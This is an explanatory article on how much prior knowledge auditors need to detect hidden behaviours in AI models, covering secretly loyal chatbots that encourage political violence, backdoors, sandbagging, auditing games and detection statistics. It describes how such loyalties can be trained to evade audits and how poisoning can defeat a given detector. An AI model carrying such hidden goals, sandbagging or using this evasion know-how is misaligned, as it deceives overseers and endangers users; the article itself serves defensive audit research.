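# How much auditors must know about a threat to detect it

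## What a model audit looks for and what the auditor may know beforehand

A model audit examines an AI model for behaviour that its users or developers would not want. The auditor may be a person, a team or another AI system. Much of the work is ordinary testing, in which the auditor questions the model and reads its answers. This finds faults that appear often, but is much less effective at finding hidden behaviours. A hidden behaviour is a disposition that ordinary use and testing do not reveal, usually because it appears only in circumstances that a tester has no particular reason to create.

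An auditor's chance of finding a hidden behaviour depends partly on what they know or assume about it before the audit begins. Some papers call this prior knowledge "side-information".

### A running example

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built chatbots that behave normally in almost every conversation. But if a user already holds extreme views, and acting on them would benefit one particular politician, the chatbots encourage the user to act, even when the act is sabotage or political violence. To build them, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on about 60,000 synthetic conversations.

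Three of the paper's sample exchanges show how narrow the behaviour is. When a user asks how to deal permanently with the enemies of the politician, called A in the paper, the chatbot offers encouragement and operational steps. It suggests supporting political organisations and advocacy groups to another user, who feels helpless about A's situation and asks what an ordinary person can do. When a user hints at drastic action for a different politician, the chatbot refuses.

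The trigger of a hidden behaviour, which Lamerton and Roger call the activation condition, is the input or situation that sets it off. In the example, the trigger requires that the user hold extreme views and that the act benefit A. The target is what the behaviour produces once triggered, which here is encouragement to commit extreme acts on A's behalf.

Politician A is the principal, the person or group whose interests a secretly loyal model serves. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has intentionally made it advance a principal's interests without users, operators and auditors knowing. The agenda sorts these loyalties by how broad the trigger is and how broad the resulting actions are. The narrowest loyalty would produce one fixed output in response to a password. The broadest would have the model examine every conversation for a chance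 to help its principal and decide for itself how to do so. The loyalty of the chatbot in the example is fairly narrow, though its trigger is not a password.

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a trigger and target that somebody has deliberately built into a model. The simplest kind uses a fixed phrase as its trigger. For example, Lamerton and Roger trained another model to answer the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" with a declaration of love for A. The politician's chatbot has a backdoor too, but people can express extreme views in too many ways for a list of suspicious phrases to cover. Some triggers are even more abstract. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a model to write secure code when its prompt describes a single assistant, and to insert a vulnerability when the prompt describes several AI agents working together.

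Hidden behaviour can also arise without a backdoor. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, in July 2025 the chatbot Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, Musk's company xAI, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

### Model organisms and auditing games

Researchers cannot easily measure how well audits work on commercial models, because nobody has a full list of the flaws those models might have hidden in them. They therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. *Model organisms of misalignment*, a proposal from researchers at Anthropic, explains that testing whether a technique catches deception requires a case where the deception is known to exist. The chatbot loyal to A is a model organism, as are the 56 models with planted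 behaviours that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released in *AuditBench*, a benchmark for auditing tools.

In an auditing game, one team hides a behaviour in a model and another team, not told what it is, tries to find it. The idea comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger reported it in a November 2019 forum post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Olah said described his views fairly accurately. In Olah's version, one researcher alters a neural network, perhaps so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A second researcher then has to work out the exact change from the altered network alone, using interpretability tools and without looking at its errors.

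### Knowledge and access

An auditor's knowledge of the threat is separate from their access, which is what they can inspect. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box audit, they also see its weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activations (the values it computes while processing a text). The auditor may also have access to the training data.

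An auditor can have a great deal of access and almost no knowledge. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an auditor who has all the weights of a suspect model, the base model it came from and a few ordinary fine-tuned versions of that base, but may not run the suspect model. The auditor has no examples of the bad behaviour, no idea of the trigger and no reason to think a backdoor exists. Conversely, in one of Lamerton and Roger's tests, the auditor could only chat with the model but knew both the principal and the conditions under which the loyalty would appear.

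Experiments can vary an auditor's access to a model while holding its knowledge of the threat fixed. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its true capabilities during a test. The auditing team received five models and knew that some might be sandbagging, but not which, or on which tests. In one phase the team could read transcripts, prompt the models and examine their activations. In the next phase it could also train them. The team wasn't told how well it had done between phases, so only its access changed, apart from what it had learned on its own.

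The distinction between access and knowledge blurs for older models and training data. An auditor can have access to a copy of an older model but lack the knowledge needed to trust it. An auditor may also have millions of training conversations without knowing that a few hundred are poisoned, or may know that somebody poisoned the data but never be allowed to see it.

### Kinds of prior knowledge

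Six kinds of prior knowledge recur in the research. The table applies each of them to the chatbot that is loyal to politician A.

| What the auditor knows | In the running example |
|---|---|
| That something may be hidden | The chatbot may have an objective it does not disclose. |
| The class of behaviour | The chatbot may be secretly loyal to somebody. |
| The target | The chatbot may encourage extreme acts that help A. |
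| The trigger's form | The behaviour depends on the user's views and not on a code word. |
| A clean reference | The auditor has the original model and trusts it to be free of the loyalty. |
| The training procedure and data | The loyalty came from fine-tuning on synthetic conversations, and the auditor may know what some of them contained. |

An auditor may have some of these without the others. One auditor may have a clean reference and know nothing else. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes a method for roughly this situation. The method needs a trusted model and a collection of harmless text, but no description of the behaviour, its subject or its trigger. Another auditor may know the target exactly, down to the sentence that a backdoored model will print, but know nothing about what triggers it.

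An auditor who knows the trigger's form is also still far from knowing the trigger. If the auditor knows only that it is "a phrase of up to five words", there are an enormous number of phrases to try. The facts also overlap in the running example. An auditor who learns the principal's name learns part of the target, because the acts help A, and part of the trigger, because the chatbot responds only when A stands to benefit.

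The hints in an auditing game are true because the organisers wrote them, but outside a game, prior knowledge may be only a suspicion. An auditor who wrongly believes that the politician's chatbot responds to a code word could spend the whole audit trying code words.

### Four kinds of success

Researchers use "detection" to mean several different things. An auditor may say that a model is compromised, name the behaviour, make the behaviour occur, or reconstruct the full trigger rule. For the chatbot, the full rule would be that the user must hold extreme views and the act must help A. It would also have to correctly predict that the chatbot refuses an extremist who supports somebody else and gives harmless advice to a moderate who supports A.

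An auditor can make the behaviour occur without learning the rule that triggers it. Suppose the auditor plays an angry supporter of politician A and the chatbot recommends violence. The chatbot might encourage any violent user, or it might encourage any supporter of A whatever they ask. To tell these possibilities apart, the auditor needs matched conversations that change one thing at a time, such as the politician's name or the strength of the user's views.

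An auditor can also identify the behaviour but fail to produce it. They might learn of the loyalty from a leaked document, test it in a conversation that meets every condition, and get a normal answer. In Lamerton and Roger's main models, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that should have triggered it. If an auditor's conversations were equally good and independent of one another, one conversation would miss the behaviour 30% of the time, and three would all miss it about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). An auditor's conversations may well resemble the training examples less closely than the test conversations did, which would make misses more common.

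An auditor can identify a hidden behaviour more or less precisely. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, studied models that had picked up hidden behaviours by imitating other models. An AI auditor read some of each model's answers and described the hidden behaviour, without a list of candidates. Under the most direct of three prompts, the auditor identified at least the topic from three answers in 78% of trials. Even with fifty answers, it described the behaviour exactly in only 49%. One model favoured animal welfare and withheld information from users who might harm animals. The auditor typically found the advocacy but missed the withholding, arguably the part a developer would most want to know about.

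In the sandbagging game, auditors wanted to bring out capabilities that some models were hiding. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full performance every time. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so auditors could bring out a hidden capability this way but could not tell from a jump in the score which models had been sandbagging.

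Prior knowledge also limits which of these achievements are still possible. An auditor who has been given A's name can only confirm that A is the principal. An auditor who knows both the principal and the conditions can only check whether the behaviour occurs, and success at this check is not comparable with success at an open search.

### False positives and clean models

A false positive is an alarm about a model that has no hidden behaviour. The detection rate is the share of compromised models, or of audits of them, that result in an alarm. It means little on its own, because an auditor who calls every model compromised has a detection rate of 100%.

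Wang and Mannby came close to this case. They gave an AI auditor 36 unlabelled samples of their altered model's output and asked whether the model followed a hidden policy, repeating the audit ten times with different samples. The auditor answered yes all ten times, but it also answered yes in nine of ten audits of the unmodified base model, so the answer was close to worthless for telling the two apart. The auditor's description of the trigger was much more useful, because it named the real trigger, the multi-agent setting, in nine of the ten audits of the altered model and in none of the ten audits of the base model.

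That result comes from only one altered model and one clean one, and zero false alarms in ten tries is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in four. The samples also included both single-agent and multi-agent settings, so the auditor could see the contrast without having to think of comparing them. An auditor who had to choose the test situations would have had a harder job.

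The cost of false positives depends on how rare compromised models are. Let *p* be the share of compromised models among those audited, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The probability that a flagged model really is compromised is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose that one model in a hundred is compromised. With Wang and Mannby's yes-or-no rates, *d* = 1 and *f* = 0.9, an alarm raises the probability that a model is compromised from 1% to about 1.1%. If the false-positive rate *f* were 1% instead, an alarm would raise it to about 50%.

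One reason an audit can wrongly flag a clean model is that the model will invent a secret if pressed. Prasanna and colleagues ran their auditor on an ordinary Llama model, with no planted behaviour, under a prompt that forbade it to deny having a goal. After fifty answers, the auditor concluded that nothing was hidden in only 8% of trials. It usually reported a goal of maximising user engagement, which the model had made up. Under the two less insistent prompts, the auditor concluded that nothing was hidden in about half of trials. An audit that relies on leading questions may therefore collect many false confessions.

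Another reason is that the suspicious behaviour may be common. Lamerton and Roger had an automated auditor, fully informed about the loyalty, play extreme supporters of A. Human annotators found loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of the conversations with the smallest trained model, and in 70% of those with the same model before any loyalty training. Each group had only 20 conversations, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the untrained model had no loyalty to A and was apparently just willing to go along with extreme requests. Scoring can also add errors. An AI judge flagged 106 exchanges from the researchers' scripted tests as evidence of the loyalty, and the researchers confirmed 71 after checking each by hand.

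The difficulty of a test on clean models depends on which models it uses. An untouched base model may make the test too easy, since real models have harmless oddities. Taylor and colleagues let the hiding team give its honest models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. In the game's first phase, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models but also flagged all three honest ones.

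## How missing knowledge raises the cost of a search

An auditor who does not know what triggers a hidden behaviour has to search for the trigger, and basic probability gives a rough estimate of how long that takes. The estimate assumes that test conversations are independent, that the behaviour appears at a fixed rate when its trigger is present, and that the auditor recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. If the auditor works from a list of candidate triggers, the estimate also assumes that the real one is on the list. Real audits violate all of these assumptions to some extent.

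### Searching without knowing the trigger

Let *p* be the share of prompts that contain the trigger, and let *q* be the firing rate, which is the probability that the behaviour appears when the trigger is present. A prompt picked at random then produces the behaviour with probability *pq*. The probability that *n* such prompts all fail to produce it is (1 − *pq*)ⁿ, so the auditor sees it at least once with probability

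1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

Suppose that the behaviour fires 70% of the time, like the loyalty to politician A, and that its trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 generic prompts (an invented figure). Then *pq* is 0.00007. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, (1 − *pq*)ⁿ must fall to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00007) ≈ 42,800 prompts.

An auditor who knows the trigger can include it in every prompt, which makes *p* equal to 1. The formula gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.3 ≈ 2.5, so three prompts are enough. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger needs about 14,000 times as many.

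Vaguer knowledge helps too. If the auditor suspects only that the trigger is political, and 1 political prompt in 100 contains it, the search takes about 430 prompts. The value of *p* therefore depends on where the prompts come from. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots give extremely long or repetitive answers to random prompts. They built the prompts with the help of a language model, and using a different one changed the measured rate for the same chatbot by a factor of up to 100.

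The fixed firing rate is also a simplification. If 70% of triggering prompts always work and the rest never do, an auditor who tries one of them three times will miss the behaviour 30% of the time instead of 3%, and only trying different prompts will lower that risk. When rates differ between prompts, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ), where each *r* is the rate for one prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this formula to estimate the risk from many different queries.

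In practice, some prompts produce unsafe answers more often than others. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark on a small Qwen model, first 5 times each and then 150. The share of unsafe answers stayed at about 7.5%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554.

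### Searching a list of candidates

Suppose the auditor suspects a secret loyalty and lists 50 possible principals and 40 possible triggers. Testing all 2,000 pairs with 20 conversations each takes 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger propose this kind of sweep, giving 20 automated conversations per pair as an example, but consider it prohibitively expensive for even a moderately broad list.

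Three conversations would be enough to see a behaviour that occurs 70% of the time. The other 17 help reveal less frequent behaviours, since 20 conversations have a 95% chance of revealing one that occurs at least 14% of the time. The larger sample also gives the auditor a rate to compare with that of a clean model.

| What the auditor knows | Pairs left to test | Conversations | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
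| Neither fact | 2,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| The trigger | 50 | 1,000 | 5.3 |
| The principal | 40 | 800 | 5.6 |
| Both | 1 | 20 | 11.0 |

One bit of information halves the list, so a hint that divides the list by *k* provides log₂ *k* bits. In the earlier example, knowing the trigger gave the auditor about 13.8 bits.

A bit of information saves more conversations early in the search than late. A hint that narrows the 50 principals to 10 provides 2.3 bits and saves 32,000 conversations. Learning which of the 10 is the true principal provides another 3.3 bits but saves only 7,200.

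Even without a definite hint, an auditor can save time by testing the most likely candidates first. If all 2,000 pairs are equally likely, finding the right one takes about 20,000 conversations on average. If the auditor correctly gives five principals a combined probability of one half and starts with them, the average falls to about 12,000.

### Testing many candidates at once

Because clean models sometimes encourage extreme acts too, one instance is not enough evidence against a suspect model. The auditor has to judge whether the model does so unusually often. The longer the list the auditor checks, the more likely it is that some item on it will show a high rate by chance.

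A result is commonly called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. For a one-sided test, this means a rate at least 1.64 standard errors above the clean model's, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. This threshold is reasonable for a single test, but if the auditor tests 2,000 pairs and at most one is real, about 100 of the others will pass by chance.

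The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 2,000 pairs must meet a threshold of 0.0025%, or about 4.06 standard errors. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

The stricter threshold requires more data. For a 90% chance of passing, the expected result must lie 1.28 standard errors above the threshold, for a total of 2.93 standard errors without the correction and 5.34 with it. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of conversations, so each test needs (5.34 / 2.93)² ≈ 3.3 times as much data. If 20 conversations were enough for a single test, each pair would need about 67 with the correction, and the whole sweep about 133,000.

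Extending the list further raises the threshold only slowly. With 200,000 pairs instead of 2,000, each test would need about 4.6 times as much data as a test run on its own, up from 3.3 times. Most of the extra work would come from having 100 times as many pairs to test.

An auditor can avoid much of the cost of the correction by testing in two stages. Testing all 2,000 pairs at the lenient threshold takes 40,000 conversations and leaves about 100 suspects. Retesting those with fresh conversations, at a threshold corrected for 100 tests, takes about 5,000 more. The drawback is that a real loyalty has to pass twice, which lowers its chance of detection from 90% to about 81%. (These figures treat chance fluctuations as following a bell curve, which is only roughly true for 20 conversations.)

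Physicists call the same problem the look-elsewhere effect. A new particle can appear as a bump in a graph of collision data, but physicists often don't know its mass, so they look for a bump anywhere in a wide range. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) reviews the methods for correcting for this. When the ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson, the signal was 5.9 standard deviations above the background at one mass, or 5.1 after allowing for the whole range of masses searched. A bump that large was about 100 times more likely to arise by chance somewhere in the range than at one mass chosen beforehand. Physicists call this ratio the trial factor, and *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (2010) introduced a quick way to estimate it.

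It is sometimes unclear how many tests a statistical correction should count. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that particle physics was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, enough to expect several four-standard-deviation flukes, though no single experiment had run that many tests. An auditor who informally tries hundreds of prompts and reports the most alarming transcript has a similar problem, because nobody kept a list of the prompts tried.

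Grosso and colleagues also describe a program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones with no particle in them. The first experimenter to use it picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the real one. Auditors could test themselves the same way by mixing transcripts from a clean model with those from the model they are auditing.

### What a failed search shows

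A search that finds nothing still puts an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs. If the true rate is *r*, then *n* independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For more than about 30 trials, this limit is close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect.

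The upper limit on the rate falls slowly as more prompts are tested. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers with none harmful.

The limit also applies only to the kind of situation tested. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the 3/*n* rule separately to subgroups of patients, such as age groups. Likewise, if only 40 of an auditor's 40,000 conversations mention politician A, the limit for conversations about A is about 7.5%, even though the overall limit is below 0.01%.

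Failing to notice a behaviour also weakens the result. An auditor who recognises only half of the examples needs twice as many trials for the same limit, and one who doesn't know what to look for may need several examples before noticing a pattern. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, allowed for this at OpenAI when they checked about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none.

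The 3/*n* rule would give a limit of about 0.0004%. The researchers used 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher, mainly because they assumed only that their audit would catch a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds accounts for much less of the difference.

A search that finds nothing needs no correction for multiple testing if the chatbot can have only one principal and one trigger, because only one pair on the list can be the true one. To rule out the whole list, the auditor needs each test to have a high chance of catching its own pair, however many tests there are. Grosso and colleagues explain that physicists likewise apply no look-elsewhere correction when they rule out a particle at a given mass. An auditor who wants to rule out several simultaneous loyalties does need a correction, like the one Williams and colleagues made for their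 ten kinds of misbehaviour.

A search that finds nothing is more convincing when the auditors know the threat. Kaur imagines a test that brings out harm in 90% of attempts on a dangerous model and 10% on a safe one. One clean result on this test is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark where the dangerous model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and the safe model half as often.

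### When the list omits the truth

If the true principal is not on the auditor's list, more conversations about the listed principals will not reveal the loyalty. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot is secretly loyal and, if it is, an 80% chance that the true pair is on the list. The auditor runs a search that would catch a listed loyalty 95% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and the search finds nothing.

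By Bayes' rule, the probability of a secret loyalty falls from 10% to about 2.6%. Repeating the entire search would lower it only to about 2.2%, and further repeats would barely lower it more. If the auditor had been certain the list was complete, the first search would have lowered the probability to about 0.6% and the second to 0.03%.

After the first failed search, about five-sixths of the remaining probability is on loyalties not on the list, so the auditor would do better to use the next 40,000 conversations to test new candidates. But an auditor who gave unlisted loyalties zero probability at the start would never reach this conclusion, whatever the results.

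An incomplete list can also produce a wrong answer, because some candidate will always score highest. When Lamerton and Roger ran fully informed tests on one of their chatbots, they saw loyal behaviour 18% of the time with A as the supposed principal, and 4–8% of the time with each of four other politicians. An auditor whose list contained only those four might have named the one at 8% as the principal. A comparison with a clean model would help prevent this mistake, though it would not reveal A.

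### Learning from partial successes

The calculations so far assume that every wrong guess is equally uninformative. If a half-right guess produced a weaker version of the behaviour, the auditor could find the principal first, in at most 50 tests, and then the trigger, in at most 40. At 20 conversations per test, this would take at most 1,800 conversations instead of 40,000.

The advantage grows with the number of things to get right. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents attempting dangerous multi-step tasks, but similar arithmetic applies to an auditor's search. Let *s* be a small probability of success at each of *k* steps, and let *B* be the number of attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its probability of finishing is about *Bsᵏ*. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the probability is about (*Bs*)ᵏ/*k*!.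 With four steps, a 1 in 1,000 chance of success at each step and 100 attempts, the probabilities are about 1 in 10 billion and 4 in a million.

Some behaviours come in degrees, so an auditor can find weaker examples first and work towards stronger ones. Eshra and colleagues searched for prompts that make a chatbot produce at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). They kept the tenth of prompts that produced the longest answers, generated variations on them, and repeated the process with a higher threshold each time. Using 3,700 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one setting, they estimated that about 1 in 3,000 of their random prompts had this effect. Random sampling would need about 9,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. Each further tenfold drop in the rate adds about 900 tests to their method, but multiplies the number that random sampling needs by ten. They checked the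 method's accuracy only at rates high enough to measure directly.

Failures on some prompts can also help predict which other prompts will fail. Broadwater and Broadwater used the first five answers to each prompt to train a program that predicts which prompts are risky. Among prompts with no failures so far, 41% of those it ranked in the riskiest tenth failed in further testing of the Qwen model, compared with 16% overall. The improvement was smaller for a Gemma model.

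A hidden behaviour is harder to find when it rarely appears outside its exact trigger, and whoever builds it can train it to be that narrow. Lamerton and Roger trained their main chatbots on near misses, such as extreme users who support a different politician, as well as on true triggers. These chatbots showed the loyalty in at most 2.5% of test conversations with the right principal but the wrong circumstances, compared with 22% for a version trained without near misses. In 20 such conversations, that version would almost certainly show the loyalty at least once, so the auditor could identify the principal before looking for the trigger. The main chatbots would have at most a 40% chance of showing it, and some apparent hits could be scoring errors.

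## Why a detector must assume something about the threat

An auditor who works through a list of candidate triggers assumes that the real one is on the list. A universal detector, which would catch any backdoor whatever its trigger and target, would not need that assumption. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that no universal detector can guarantee better results than random guessing unless the range of possible training data is very small. This holds even for detectors that can read a model's weights or even its whole training set.

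### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues describe detection as a choice between two possibilities. A developer collects *N* training examples, each an input and its label. If there is no attack, all of them come from the clean distribution, which gives the probability of every possible example in ordinary data. If there is an attack, the attacker replaces each example with probability γ, drawing the replacement from a backdoor distribution. In both cases, the developer trains a model on the resulting examples by a standard method. A coin toss decides whether there is an attack, and the detector has to say whether there was one.

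The detector's error, α, is its probability of answering wrongly, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. To guarantee an error of 0.05, a detector must achieve it for every allowed combination of clean data and attack. Nobody could detect an attack that barely changed the data, so the definition requires the clean and backdoor distributions to be at least 1 − β apart in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of examples. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. With β = 0.1, some set of examples must be at least 90 percentage points more likely under the backdoor distribution than under the clean one.

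Pichler and colleagues then compare four detectors with increasing amounts of information.

| Detector | What it receives | Lowest error it can guarantee if there are infinitely many possible examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model detector | The trained model and some clean examples | 50% |
| Data detector | The training set and some clean examples | 50% |
| Clean-distribution detector | The training set and the exact clean distribution | 50% |
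| Fully informed detector | The training set, the exact clean distribution and the exact backdoor distribution | Close to 0%, with enough training data |

Each detector can do anything that the one above it can. A detector with the training set can train the model itself, and one with the clean distribution can generate any number of clean examples. Proving the 50% result for the clean-distribution detector therefore also proves it for the others. That detector has more information about normal data than any real auditor, but it lacks information about the attack.

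### How an attack can leave no trace

The proof uses poisoned examples that each look ordinary on their own. Suppose there are a million possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker picks 100,000 of them at random and draws every poisoned example from this pool. The clean and poisoned distributions are far apart, because the pool contains all of the poisoned examples but only 10% of the clean ones. But a detector without a list of the pool cannot tell whether a given example came from it.

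The only clue is repetition. Draws from a pool of 100,000 produce duplicates sooner than draws from a million. Until a poisoned example repeats, the poisoned training set is statistically identical to a clean one. This leads to a minimum size for the training set:

*N* ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln(2α))² + (β|*X*| − 1) ln(1/(2α)) ).

Here *N* is the number of training examples, α is the error that the detector guarantees, |*X*| is the number of possible examples, and β sets how much the two distributions may overlap. For α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and a million possible examples, ln(2α) is about −2.303, so

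*N* ≥ −1.15 + √(1.33 + 99,999 × 2.303) ≈ 479.

No detector of the first three kinds can guarantee a 5% error with fewer than 479 training examples, and it may need far more. Pichler and colleagues also prove that a large enough training set always exists if the number of possible examples is finite, because a detector can then compare how often each example occurs with how often it should occur. For the same figures, their formula for a sufficient size gives about 11 trillion examples, even if the attacker has replaced all of them.

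The poisoning rate γ does not appear in the minimum, because the proof treats every example as if it could be poisoned. If the attacker replaces only 1% of the examples, only those can produce the repeats that reveal the poisoning, and the same reasoning gives a minimum about a hundred times larger, roughly 48,000. The number of clean examples available for comparison does not appear either, so collecting more does not lower the minimum.

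The minimum grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples, which is enormous for most kinds of data. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in this format, Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum of 10⁹⁴² training images at α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, but MNIST has 60,000. At the same settings, the minimum is about 10 for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and about 100,000 for a table of heart-disease patients. The minimum is also very large for text. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions, which puts the minimum above 10⁴⁶ at α = 0.05 and β = 0.1.

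### Why knowing the attack helps so much

The fully informed detector has a list of the pool. If the attacker has replaced the whole training set, this detector can check a single example and raise an alarm if that example is in the pool. It catches every attack and wrongly flags clean data 10% of the time, so its error is 5%. It needs one example, while the clean-distribution detector needs at least 479.

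The advantage is smaller when the attacker poisons less of the data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the share of training examples in the pool rises from 10% to 10.9%, and the fully informed detector needs about 12,500 examples to detect the rise with a 5% error. It would need the same number if there were a trillion possible examples instead of a million, as long as the pool was still a tenth of them. The clean-distribution detector's minimum, however, grows with the number of possible examples.

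Even with full information, a detector can fail. If the poisoning rate is 1% and the training set has only 50 examples, the error is at least 25% for any attack, mainly because the set often contains no poisoned examples.

No real auditor has an exact description of the attack, but Pichler and colleagues show that being right about the kind of attack is sometimes enough. Suppose the auditor correctly assumes that the clean data and the attack belong to some restricted family. For some families, an algorithm that studies enough clean data can learn to recognise poisoned data almost as well as the best possible rule for each attack. A data detector's error can then get arbitrarily close to the fully informed detector's.

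### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible attack, but detectors can still work against particular kinds of attack, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that many do. An auditor could also achieve a low average error over the attacks they consider likely. That average would depend on their judgement of what is likely, which is itself an assumption about the threat.

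In the proof, clean data is spread evenly over all possible examples. Real clean data, such as photographs or conversations, is not, but the same argument works as long as ordinary examples rarely repeat.

A more serious objection is that the definition does not require the attack to do any harm. In the proof, the poisoned examples are ordinary ones with ordinary labels, and a model trained on them might behave well. An auditor of the politician's chatbot is looking for conversations that taught it loyalty, not an odd selection of harmless ones. The auditor might be able to detect conversations that teach loyalty from their content.

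Pichler and colleagues construct a harmful attack, but it defeats only one detector at a time. In their example, the clean data forms two clusters of points, one for each label. The detector adjusts the points for their labels, projects them onto a line, and checks whether the results follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows which line it uses can flip labels and move points so that the projected values look the same as before. When about half of the 150 examples are poisoned, the trained classifier draws its boundary in the wrong place and the detector finds nothing unusual. A detector that used a different line could notice the change.

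Real attackers also face limits that the theorem ignores. If they poison training data, the model has to learn the trigger from examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the model learns the trigger rule only from the labels of its training examples. Any procedure that installs such a backdoor is also a method of learning its rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the procedure and recover the rule.

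Kaneko tested this on four language models with triggers that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was computationally hard to learn. The result limits how obscure a working trigger can be, but an auditor who doesn't yet know of a backdoor has no labelled examples of its trigger to learn from.

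Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, obtain a guarantee by restricting the attacker. The backdoor must work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the altered function must belong to a known class. The defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. It predicts the function's output on that input from the function's outputs on other inputs. It repeats the prediction with different samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the actual output.

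The defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class. ε is the share of inputs on which the altered function may differ from the original. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs for which it can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. A smaller ε makes this defence more reliable because the function's other answers are a better guide to the original. But a rarer trigger makes the work harder for an auditor who has to search for it.

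The guarantee depends on the trigger being random. An attacker who could choose the trigger and both functions could make the original and altered functions interchangeable, so that no defender could tell them apart. The guarantee is also weak for large neural networks, because a network's VC dimension grows with its size. Separate impossibility results, based on cryptography, apply to defenders with limited computing power.

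In black-box testing, the missing assumption may concern how people will use the model. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers an evaluator who estimates a model's average harm in use from *m* random test prompts. Suppose that the trigger occurs in a share ε of test prompts and a share δ of real ones, and that it raises the average harm by *L* on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the evaluator's expected error is at least

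(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If the trigger occurs in 1 of 10,000 test prompts but in half of real ones, and *L* = 1, 1,000 tests leave an expected error of at least 0.11. An evaluator who knew the distribution of real prompts could sample from it and would probably see the problem within a few tries.

### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

An auditor who finds a trigger may still not know whether anybody planted it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature a model learns to use. As a demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained classifier more likely to call it a cat. An auditor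 who looked through the training data would find that the pictures of cats with hats were correctly labelled.

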